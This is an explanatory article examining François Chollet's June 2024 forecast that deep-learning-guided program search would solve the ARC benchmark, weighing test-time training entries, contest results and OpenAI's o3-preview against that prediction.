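# François Chollet's 2024 forecast that program search guided by deep learning would solve ARC

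## What Chollet and Knoop predicted in June 2024, and why

François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. It consists of 1,000 small visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. They did badly on ARC for years, even as their scores on other tests rose towards human level.

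On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a contest with a little over $1 million in prizes for progress on ARC. They announced it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. In the interview, Chollet predicted that larger LLMs alone would not solve the puzzles, but that a hybrid of program search and deep learning would. Three kinds of system have since raised the scores: models retrained on each puzzle, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and LLMs that write programs and run them. Whether any of them counts as the hybrid Chollet predicted depends on the exact wording of his forecast, which leaves some room for interpretation.

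### The puzzles and the prize

A computer receives each puzzle as grids of whole numbers, with one number per colour. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, gives a very small example in its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. Here a slash separates the two rows of each grid, and 0 is the background.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
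| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The single coloured cell fills the grid, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. Real puzzles are larger. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) allowed grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, with rules such as "extend the diagonal line and let it rebound off the red obstacle" or "find the shape that appears most often". The solver must work out the output's height and width as well as the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell fails the puzzle. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which is a small child's understanding of objects, counting, simple geometry and basic physics.

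The public training set has 400 easier puzzles, and the public evaluation set has 400 harder ones. The semi-private set has another 100, which the organisers show only to models they test themselves. The private set has the last 100, which they use only in the offline competition. Scores on different sets are not directly comparable. The public puzzles are also on GitHub, a code-sharing site that LLM developers use for training data. The organisers now call the whole collection ARC-AGI-1, because a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

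The Grand Prize of $500,000 was for the first team to reach 85% on the private set. On the podcast Knoop wrongly described 85% as the lower bound of the human average. A day later he took the blame in a correction from ARC Prize (2024), which explained that researchers had tested people only on the easier training puzzles and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) traced the number to a New York University study in which online workers averaged about 84% on forty training puzzles. Better data came that September from *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), in which 1,729 people averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the harder public evaluation set. The threshold was therefore about 20 points above the average person's score on the harder puzzles.

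Contestants' programs also had to run on one Nvidia P100, an ageing graphics chip, for at most 12 hours, an average of 7.2 minutes for each of 100 puzzles. They had no internet connection, so they could not use GPT-4 or Claude. ARC Prize defended the computing limit by arguing that intelligence means learning efficiently, which brute force with unlimited computing would not demonstrate. The organisers opened a second leaderboard, outside the official prize, for systems that use commercial models. A large laboratory could therefore score above 85% without winning the prize. Knoop told Patel that in that case the contest would continue until somebody published a solution that others could reproduce.

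### Why Chollet expected search to succeed

Chollet argued that an LLM has too few parameters to store its training text word for word, so it compresses the text into reusable fragments of procedure, which Chollet calls "vector programs". Given a prompt, the model retrieves one or more of these programs and applies them to the input. Chollet conceded to Patel that this lets LLMs generalise somewhat, but only to cases close to what they have seen. Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places. By Chollet's account, LLMs could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine, whereas a system that understood the cipher could handle any shift.

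ARC is hard for such a system because every puzzle calls for a program that is not in the store. Chollet ruled out the grid format as an explanation because an LLM that has practised on some ARC puzzles copes well with small variations of them. He also ruled out complexity, because the solution to any puzzle is short when written in Python. Patel suggested that the middle layers of an LLM might already be combining stored pieces into new programs. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet answered, but he said the models should then be able to do ARC. Much of the case against LLMs therefore rested on their low ARC scores and would weaken once those scores rose.

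Deep learning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures a network's error and computes how to adjust each parameter to reduce it. This makes efficient use of computing power, but it requires many examples close to whatever the network will face later, and an ARC puzzle supplies only about three. Discrete program search learns by trying combinations of operations from a small language, such as rotating a grid or finding its largest object, until one combination turns every demonstration input into its output. Two or three examples can be enough, but the number of possible combinations makes the search difficult.

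Chollet put the usual toolkit for ARC at 100 to 200 operations. If the toolkit has 150 and a program is a plain sequence with one operation per step, there are 150⁴, or about 506 million, programs of four steps, and 150⁶, or about 11 trillion, of six. A machine that checked a million programs a second would need over eight minutes for the four-step programs, more than the contest's 7.2 minutes, and about 130 days for the six-step ones. If a neural network used the puzzle to narrow each step to the 5 most promising operations, the counts would fall to 5⁴ = 625 and 5⁶ = 15,625, which the same machine would check in a fraction of a second.

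Narrowing the search makes it faster, but the search can then find a solution only if the network suggests the right operation at every step. If the right operation is among its five suggestions 90% of the time, independently at each step, the search can find a six-step solution in only 53% of cases (0.9⁶), and in fewer with a less accurate network.

Chollet proposed a system whose "outer structure" is discrete program search. Within that search, one deep-learning model suggests the most likely next step, and another evaluates the unfinished program to determine whether to continue or to back up and try something else. The programs are built from a bank of modules, some of them ordinary algorithms and some small neural networks. Chollet compared this to chess, where a player uses intuition to choose a few lines of play to calculate.

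Most of this predated the podcast. In the 2019 paper, Chollet had already called ARC a benchmark for program synthesis, which means constructing a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. He had also sketched a solver that generates candidate programs from a purpose-built language and keeps the best three. The neural guide was the main addition. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, an October talk, recalled that Chollet had correctly predicted that program synthesis would win the first ARC contest in 2020. Brute-force program search solved about a fifth of the puzzles, while GPT-3 scored zero.

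By June 2024, an LLM-based entry by Jack Cole held the record at about 35%, with pure search close behind. The two approaches had almost nothing in common, and Chollet bet that combining them, by using deep learning to guide program search, would solve ARC. ARC Prize described this kind of guided search as something that "we haven't really seen in practice so far".

### The claims and their hedges

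The interview contains five statements that later events could bear out or refute. The times are those of the transcript that Patel published.

| Time | Claim | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 0:02:02 | Chollet: an LLM will not reach 80% within a year | "Pretty skeptical", then "I'm not saying it's not going to happen" |
| from 0:48:28 | Chollet: a discrete search with deep learning as its guide "would solve ARC" | No hedge, no date |
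| 0:55:37 | Chollet: the reasoning part is "very hard and unobvious", and scaling up the memory is easy | "My intuition" |
| 1:08:47 | Knoop: nobody will reach 85% in 2024, and ARC will take years | "We don't expect", "my prior" |
| 1:27:36 | Chollet: the people who win will be those who merge deep learning with discrete program search | "Probably" on the need for some deep learning; no hedge on the merger |

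Some of these predictions are easier to prove wrong than others. The claim that a hybrid "would solve ARC" means only that a hybrid would be enough, so a quite different system could reach 85% without refuting it. The statement at 1:27:36 is the easiest to refute, because it specifies the approach the winners will use. The claim about difficulty is the hardest to score, because neither side set a measure of "hard" beyond the time it would take.

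By October, they sounded firmer. In the talk with Knoop, Chollet said he strongly believed that a solution "built directly on top of these ideas" would beat ARC "within a few years". Knoop added that the solution would come from an outsider, not a commercial laboratory training massive models, and guessed that a model of 7 billion parameters and under 10,000 lines of code would be enough.

### The case for scaling

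Patel spent much of the interview putting the opposite view, which came largely from friends in the field who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, within a couple of years. They agreed that an LLM lacks something when it answers immediately. They compared training on text to skimming textbooks, and thought the model still needed a more deliberate way of working through the material. But they believed scaling does the hardest part by giving the model a vast library of representations to reason with. Reinforcement learning could supply the missing part by rewarding the model for written reasoning that leads to correct answers. They thought this was "relatively straightforward" and achievable in the next couple of years.

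Patel also offered evidence. Students had built the benchmarks MMLU and MATH to test progress towards AGI, and LLMs had saturated both within a few years. Scores usually rose slowly and then jumped, as models went from solving a problem once in a thousand tries to once in a hundred, then once in ten, and soon after that hardly failed. Cole's entry had reached 35% with 240 million parameters, when the leading models were about a thousand times larger. And Google's Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt, could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, which looks much like learning something new on the spot.

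Chollet thought that Gemini had found a suitable template in its enormous training data. The reply to the proposal about reinforcement learning was "That's an empirical question so we'll see."

The two sides were closer than their argument suggested. Both held that an LLM with fixed parameters, answering in one go, was not enough, and both wanted extra computation when solving a task. They disagreed about how hard that would be to add, and about whether it required a new kind of system around the network or only more training of the network itself. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a forum summary by a writer who sides with Chollet, treats the question of difficulty as critical. The same writer points out that while Patel took models' success on other benchmarks as a sign that they would solve ARC too, a sceptic could take their failure on ARC as a sign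 that the other benchmarks had never measured progress towards AGI.

### What counts as program search

Chollet's words support two ways of judging the forecast. On the narrow reading, only a system that explicitly searches over runnable programs, guided by a neural network, confirms it. This is the plain sense of the passage from 0:48:28, where Chollet puts "actual explicit discrete program search" on the outside of the system, with deep learning in a supporting role.

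The wide reading accepts any system that assembles learned pieces into a new solution at test time. It rests on a later passage, at 1:13:42, about Cole's entry. Before answering each puzzle, Cole's system updated the LLM's parameters on that puzzle's examples, a technique that the podcast calls test-time fine-tuning and that researchers now mostly call test-time training. The system doesn't search over written programs, but Chollet called it "effectively a form of program synthesis" because the update combines building blocks that the model already holds into a pattern that fits the puzzle. He said that Cole's method recombines millions of blocks very shallowly, while discrete search recombines a hundred or two very deeply, and he called the two "the same thing, just different ends of the spectrum". Chollet also considered it "legitimate" to have an LLM write Python and run it. Patel had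 asked about this approach because two friends, one of them the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had been up the night before trying it on ARC.

Chollet described fine-tuning as program synthesis on the day the contest opened, before fine-tuned models won prizes, so he was not redefining the term to fit the results. Counting fine-tuning as program synthesis still makes the forecast much easier to satisfy. The forecast then clearly excludes little more than a frozen LLM that answers from a prompt, which the scaling side did not expect to be enough either. Chollet did narrow the forecast somewhat by arguing that shallow recombination generalises only locally, so "depth of search is going to be critical".

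On either reading, a high score might not count. Chollet said that if someone generated enough ARC-style puzzles, some would overlap with the hidden ones, and a model trained on them could retrieve answers it had in effect already seen, "defeating the purpose of the benchmark". He had set out the same rule more generally in his 2019 paper, where he wanted a test that nobody could practise for in advance. The rule also made the forecast harder to disprove, because it gave a reason to discount an LLM that did well.

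But Chollet also said what would count against the sceptical view. Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% on ARC within a year would mean that the field was on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet replied (0:38:43), provided that its training had not tried to anticipate the test set. He never said exactly how much ARC-like practice would break that condition. He accepted some, to teach a language model the core knowledge that the grids require, but said "surely you don't need tens of millions of tasks to do this".

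## Models retrained on each puzzle, and the 2024 prize result

The two best ARC Prize entries of 2024 and the 2025 winner all relied on test-time training, the method behind Jack Cole's record entry. These systems adapted to each new puzzle, as Chollet had said a solver must, but they did so by adjusting a network's parameters rather than searching for a program.

### How test-time training works

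A team first trains a model on many ARC-like puzzles so that it learns to read and write grids as text. Then, for each new puzzle, the system builds a small training set from the puzzle's demonstrations, briefly trains the model on it, produces an answer and discards the changes to the model.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. The colour-filling puzzle shown earlier has three demonstrations. The system holds one out, say the third, and gives the model the other two as examples. The model must then predict 6 6 / 6 6 from 0 0 / 6 0. Because the held-out demonstration includes the right answer, the system can measure the error and adjust the parameters by gradient descent. Any of the three demonstrations can serve as the practice test, with the other two in either order, which makes 6 exercises.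 Rotations and reflections give 8 versions of each, or 48 in all, and consistent colour swaps give many more. Akyürek and colleagues capped the number at 250 per puzzle. They trained only a small set of added parameters, separate for each puzzle, and left the model's original parameters unchanged.

The updated model predicts the test output for several rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle. The system then undoes the rotation or reflection in each prediction and submits the two most common grids, since the contest rules allow two attempts. If the model has learned the puzzle's rule, its predictions should match across versions, while its mistakes are more likely to vary.

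On 80 puzzles from the public evaluation set, this procedure raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model about sixfold. Without the rotations and other transformations in training, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles. When it trained on each demonstration without the others as context, it solved 38% fewer. A model three times the size was more accurate than the smaller one before test-time training but not after it.

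### The 2024 scores

The best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). Cole's team, MindsAI, scored the 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. The ARChitects won first place and $25,000 with 53.5%. The next two entries in ARC Prize's official results scored 40%. Nobody came near the 85% needed for the Grand Prize, so it went unclaimed, as Knoop had expected. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, later reported 58% on the private set.

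The ARChitects' code page, *arc prize 2024*, lists a base model with 8 billion parameters. Knoop had guessed that 7 billion would be enough to win the Grand Prize. The ARChitects' model was about that size, but its score was over 30 points short of what the prize required.

Their entry did contain a search. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) explains that the retrained network wrote output grids as text, while a depth-first search explored continuations above a probability cut-off. The system then ranked the finished grids by how probable the network found them across several rotated and reflected views of the puzzle. This resembles Chollet's proposal because a neural network guides a discrete search, but the search is over possible answers. The system never writes down a rule that it could check by running it on the demonstrations.

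One passage of the organisers' 2024 report lists the ARChitects among the teams that combined program synthesis with direct prediction. That conflicts with another passage of the report and with Nguyen and Trinh's description, which includes no program-writing step. On the narrow reading, then, the 2024 winning entry doesn't count as what Chollet forecast.

On the wide reading it does count, and the organisers have since moved closer to that reading. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the retrained weights as a "task-specific solver program" and test-time training as a way of refining that program step by step. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, because program search and test-time training both fit something to the demonstrations and then apply it to the test grid. Cole and Osman instead credit the success of this kind of system to deep learning's broad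 perceptual reasoning, and think the field has focused too much on logical inference.

### Writing the rule or predicting the grid

The two top paper prizes of 2024 went to teams whose results bear on whether explicit programs add anything. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) won the first prize of $50,000. The team trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program that turns each input into its output, which they call induction. The other learned to produce the test output grid directly, which they call transduction. The ARChitects' network also worked this way. For induction, the system sampled thousands of programs per puzzle, discarded any that failed to reproduce the demonstrations, and ran one of the remaining programs on the test input. About 9% of the programs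 that fitted the demonstrations still gave a wrong answer on the test.

The two models solved a similar share of the public evaluation set, but each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points and found the same split, so chance doesn't explain it. Programs did better at counting and at combining several concepts, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. In the largest version, programs alone solved 38% of the puzzles and direct prediction with test-time training solved 43%. A combined system, which used direct prediction only when no program fitted, solved 56.75%.

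That version sampled 20,000 programs per puzzle, far too many for the contest's hardware. The version Li and colleagues entered sampled a few hundred, left out test-time training and scored 19% on the private set. Its programs alone scored 4% and its direct predictions 18%, so the programs added one point. The hardware limit is probably a large part of why retrained networks beat program search in the contest. It is also an argument for Chollet's design, since Li and colleagues' network wrote each program in one go, with no second model to stop it early on a bad one. They concluded that a smarter neural search over programs would be well worth pursuing.

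Akyürek and colleagues won the $20,000 second prize for papers. They measured how much test-time training adds to scores, then used Li and colleagues' models to measure how much programs add beyond that. All the scores below are for the full public evaluation set.

| Network that predicts grids | Test-time training and voting | Program writer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | No | None | 18.3% |
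| Akyürek and colleagues | Yes | None | 47.1% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Yes | Li and colleagues | 58.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | None | 53.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Li and colleagues | 61.9% |

Test-time training and voting added 29 points, and the program-writing model added another 9 to 11. The best combination came close to the average person's score on these puzzles, but the combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the hidden puzzles differed more from the training data than the public ones did. They also acknowledged that the base model might already have seen the public puzzles.

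The same experiment weakens the claim that programs and networks solve different puzzles. Li and colleagues' original grid-predicting model solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that their program-writing model solved. With Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training, it solved 73.5% of them. Many puzzles that had seemed to need a program could therefore be solved by a network retrained on each puzzle first. Still, adding programs improved the score in every combination, which supports Chollet's view that the two approaches should be combined. The combination was looser than the one he proposed, because neither model guided the other.

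Pooling many entries raises the score much further. Two weeks after the contest results, when he announced o3's score, Chollet reported that a large ensemble of Kaggle entries could reach 81% on the private set. Most of the private puzzles could therefore be solved by one or another of the low-compute systems that contestants had already built. A contestant might not have been able to enter an 81% system, because each entry in the pool had a whole contest's allowance of computing time, and no single entry scored above 56%. Pooled scores also make the underlying methods look better than they are. Chollet and colleagues report that the pooled entries of the 2020 contest scored 49%, while the winner scored about 20% alone.

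### Do the practice puzzles break Chollet's rule?

Many of the strongest systems trained on generated puzzles. Chollet had warned that some of these might overlap with the hidden ones. Li and colleagues wrote solutions to 160 public training puzzles by hand, along with code to produce new inputs for each. They used an LLM to recombine these into new puzzles. With data from other sources, their largest training set had 400,000 puzzles.

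They raised the objection themselves, under the heading "Are we cheating by training on 400k synthetic problems?" They answered that "the true training data is 160 seeds" and that the rest is computation done in advance, which they likened to dreaming. By their account, the method needs few human-made examples but a lot of computing power. Chollet published the training puzzles so that solvers could learn the core knowledge from them, and 400,000 is well short of the "tens of millions" he objected to, so the defence has some force. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a generated puzzle can resemble a hidden one whether a person or a machine wrote it.

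Networks that start with no training give a better test. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) varied how much two small networks trained before and during the test. One network, VARC, treats a puzzle as an image and has 18 million parameters. Starting from random parameters and learning only from transformed copies of each puzzle's demonstrations, it solved 35.5% of the public evaluation set. Earlier training on the public training puzzles raised its best score only to 40%. The other network, a recursive model with 7 million parameters, depended much more on earlier training, which raised its score from 19.6% to 37.5%. Giving either network about twenty times as much training on each test puzzle improved its score in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 points. These results come from single runs, so small differences don't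 mean much.

VARC could not have scored 35.5% by retrieving a puzzle seen in training, because it had seen no other puzzles. Training on generated puzzles does seem to help, though. VARC's developers had reported 54.5% after training it on some 400,000 generated examples, about 14 points above the best result without them, although the two set-ups differed in other ways. This evidence suggests that training on other puzzles accounts for a substantial part of the top scores, but that adapting to the puzzle at hand accounts for more.

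More practice puzzles don't always help. Nguyen and Trinh took the winning model of 2025, which had already trained on millions of samples, and trained it further on 1,920 real puzzles. Its average score on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also tried adding up to 95,993 puzzles they had generated, but none of these versions did better than the one trained on real puzzles.

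### The same method on harder puzzles

The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and scores fell. NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, competing as NVARC, won with a 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 24.03% on the private set and cost about $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize describes the entry as an improved version of the ARChitects' test-time training, with a lot of synthetic data and some components from a tiny recursive model. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

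Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who won the top paper prize that year, built the recursive model. It has only 7 million parameters, about a thousandth of the ARChitects' 8 billion. The network starts with a rough answer and a block of working memory, updates the memory several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its original training needed far more computing power than the contest allowed, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025). McGovern got round the limit by training a model on public puzzles beforehand and only fine-tuning it during the contest. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. It trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time, using gradient descent and no branching search, and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

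Later small networks improved much more on the older puzzles than on the newer ones. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The best model in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reached 59.5% and 11.67%. A hobby project, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and got 7% on ARC-AGI-2. This difference is roughly what one would expect from Chollet's argument about depth, but it is weak support because the newer puzzles are harder for every kind of system.

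If the models lacked depth, adding a symbolic search should help. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a program search with no neural network and combined it with NVARC's model. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. But Nguyen and Trinh averaged 28.96% with NVARC's model alone, and scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the gain could be mostly noise.

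Nguyen and Trinh's best version of NVARC's model averaged 33.06%, while a reasoning model they gave a tool for checking programs scored 56.67%. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. One of the leading entries, which Frieder (2026) described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, wrote and tested programs.

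## Whether o3's reasoning in words is program search

On 20 December 2024, six months after the podcast, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC. The best retrained network in that year's contest had reached 55.5%, on a different hidden set. o3 is a reasoning model, an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released a different model under the same name in April 2025, so ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview.

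Chollet wrote that o3-preview was in effect a form of the program search he had predicted. Others thought it was an ordinary LLM with more training, which is roughly what Patel's friends had predicted. OpenAI has published too little to show which account is right, but the test's token counts, along with later models with public weights, make the second more likely.

### What the December test measured

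ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on the 100 semi-private puzzles, one with 6 samples per puzzle and one with 1,024. A sample is one complete attempt with its own chain of thought. OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of similar models and the number of tokens, the word fragments an LLM reads and writes. The estimates have since fallen far below those in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the harder benchmark.

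| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score, semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score, public evaluation set | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens, semi-private set | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle, May 2025 estimate | $200 | $20,000 |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle, latest estimate | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The cheaper run stayed within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and took first place there. The more expensive run solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or nearly $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

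The first run produced 600 samples and the second 102,400. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation went into more samples rather than longer ones. On the public set, the average fell from about 46,000 tokens with 6 samples per task to about 23,000 with 1,024.

ARC Prize did not explain how 1,024 attempts became one answer. The most likely method is a majority vote. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that OpenAI had already reported majority votes over 64 samples for o1, the model before o3. A vote would explain why so many samples helped. For example, a model might produce the right grid in 20% of its attempts and no single wrong grid in more than 10%. Among six attempts, the right grid appears at most once about two-thirds of the time, so a vote often fails to select it. Among 1,024 attempts, the right grid appears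 about 205 times and the most common wrong grid at most about 102 times, so the right grid wins almost every vote.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. OpenAI staff said publicly that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had not tuned the finished model further for ARC. They did not make clear whether the model practised the puzzles by reinforcement learning. ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without the puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they helped. Still, 300 puzzles is very little practice compared with the 400,000 that Li and colleagues generated.

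### The chain of thought as a program

Chollet sees an LLM as a store of small programs. He wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models, unlike ordinary LLMs, can recombine these programs into a new one for a new puzzle. In his view, o3's chain of thought is the new program. It describes the solution step by step in ordinary language, and the LLM carries out the steps. For the colour-filling puzzle, the program might be "find the one coloured cell, then paint the whole grid that colour".

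Chollet suggested that o3 searches among possible chains of thought, backtracking where necessary, while an evaluator model "presumably" guides the search. He compared this to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays board games by exploring a tree of possible moves and using a neural network to decide which branches to follow.

He called this speculation and named two differences from what he had meant by program search. First, a computer cannot run a program written in English on the demonstrations. If a Python program wrongly turns 0 0 / 4 0 into 4 0 / 4 0, running it exposes the mistake at once. With an English program, another model has to judge whether the steps are right, and it may misjudge them on unfamiliar puzzles. Second, o3, as Chollet understood it, depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero could teach itself.

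The lack of runnable programs excludes o3-preview on the narrow reading of the forecast, even if Chollet was right about everything else. On the wide reading, o3-preview counts if it assembled learned pieces into new solutions, whether or not it searched.

### The case that o3 is an LLM and nothing more

Lambert had set out the opposing view a few weeks earlier, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He had at first guessed that o1 ran a shallow search with a verifier to score each step, but now argued that it needed neither. In his account, the developer gives an LLM problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions or code with tests. The model writes many chains of thought, and training makes the ones that end in a right answer more likely. Habits such as checking a step or abandoning a bad idea become more common because they earn rewards. The search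 takes place during training, and the finished model writes one token after another.

A model can then backtrack without any machinery outside it. If it writes "this fails on the second example, so try symmetry", it has explored two ideas in a single stream of text. Lambert quoted OpenAI's description of o1, which "learns to try a different approach when the current one isn't working". He had also seen a modest version of this when his team left a similar training run going longer than useful, and the model began to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain.

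Chollet thought o3's cost was evidence of search. He wrote that a puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens because the system had to explore an enormous number of paths. Lambert instead estimated the tokens per sample. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, about $5,000 per puzzle would buy some 80 million tokens, which is far too many for one chain of thought. Divided among 1,024 samples, that is about 78,000 tokens each, which a model can write in one go. ARC Prize's published token counts give a lower figure of 56,000 per sample. Repeated sampling therefore explains the cost without any tree of partial solutions.

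OpenAI's statements also fit Lambert's account better. The forum post *o3* quotes the announcement as saying that the model "is powered by further scaling up RL [reinforcement learning] beyond o1". Interconnects reported that OpenAI employees had described o3 as just a model trained with RL. Epoch AI, a research group, inferred from an OpenAI graph that the final o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1, most likely meaning compute for reasoning training. Chollet had concluded from o3's score that "architecture is everything", whereas Lambert thought the simplest explanation was that o3 used the same architecture and training method as o1, scaled up.

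### What could tell the two accounts apart

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released two reasoning models in January 2025 and described their training, but not in enough detail to reproduce them exactly. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while R1 also trained on labelled examples of reasoning. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compared them with OpenAI's models on the semi-private set. The last column gives ARC Prize's classification, which was a guess for OpenAI's models.

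| System | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Method at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | No search |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | No search |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | No search |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | No search |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | Search and sampling |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | Search and sampling |

R1-Zero did about as well as R1, so ARC Prize concluded that human-labelled reasoning is unnecessary where a computer can check the answers. It expected that a larger model of the same kind could beat ARC-AGI-1 without such labels. That conclusion weakens Chollet's second difference. R1-Zero's performance also supports Lambert, because reinforcement learning produced useful reasoning without search at test time.

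ARC Prize attributed the jump from o1's 35% to o3-preview's 75.7% partly to search, but o3-preview also had more reinforcement learning, training on the 300 practice puzzles, several samples per puzzle and perhaps a larger base model. Voting may account for a good part of the jump. A list of scores by Knoop, which Lambert reproduced, puts o1 at 32% and o1 pro at about 50%, and the research firm SemiAnalysis says o1 pro answers by taking the most common of several parallel responses.

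Some of the available evidence fits both accounts. o3-preview gained about 1.6 points for each doubling of the number of samples. ARC Prize had seen a similar curve for o1, whose accuracy rose in line with the logarithm of computing power, and had noted that brute-force search and program sampling produce it too. Run times are also ambiguous. The 6-sample run took 1.3 minutes per puzzle, so one unbroken chain of 56,000 tokens would have needed over 700 tokens a second. That is very fast for a large model of 2024, so parts of each sample may have run in parallel, or ARC Prize may have averaged the time over puzzles running side by side.

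A complete log of one o3 sample would settle the question. Chollet would be right if the log contained abandoned branches and an evaluator's scores for them, and Lambert would be right if it were one continuous text. OpenAI has not published such a log, so the next best evidence comes from models that anyone can download and inspect.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested eight such reasoning models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles. They modelled these on ConceptARC, a relative of ARC that groups its puzzles by ideas such as "inside and outside". Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, got 63.5% of the test grids right, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got 45.4%. The models ran without a search program, and they could not have memorised the answers because the puzzles were new. The result removes much of the reason for thinking that o3-preview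 must have needed a tree search, although these puzzles are easier than ARC's and the result cannot show what OpenAI did in 2024.

### Size alone, and the o3 that OpenAI released

Chollet's claim about scaling LLMs without reasoning training has held up well. On ARC, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 2% in 2023 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. OpenAI has not disclosed how large the later models are, so these scores are an imperfect test of the effect of size. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, though on a maths contest instead of ARC. DeepSeek built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing LLM, which raised its score from about 40% to 71%. But proponents of scaling had not expected size alone to be enough either.

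The released version of o3 did much worse than o3-preview. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the semi-private set. At high effort it answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and failed or timed out on the rest. It got 82% of those 37 right, but they were probably the easier ones. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored under 3%.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, with less computing power available at test time. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and had not trained it directly on ARC. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the drop in score how much the 300 practice puzzles had contributed. ARC Prize thought that 53% was still hard to explain by scaling up older methods, since models that write a single chain of thought had clustered around 30%. It suggested better sampling as one possible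 explanation, and again called this speculative.

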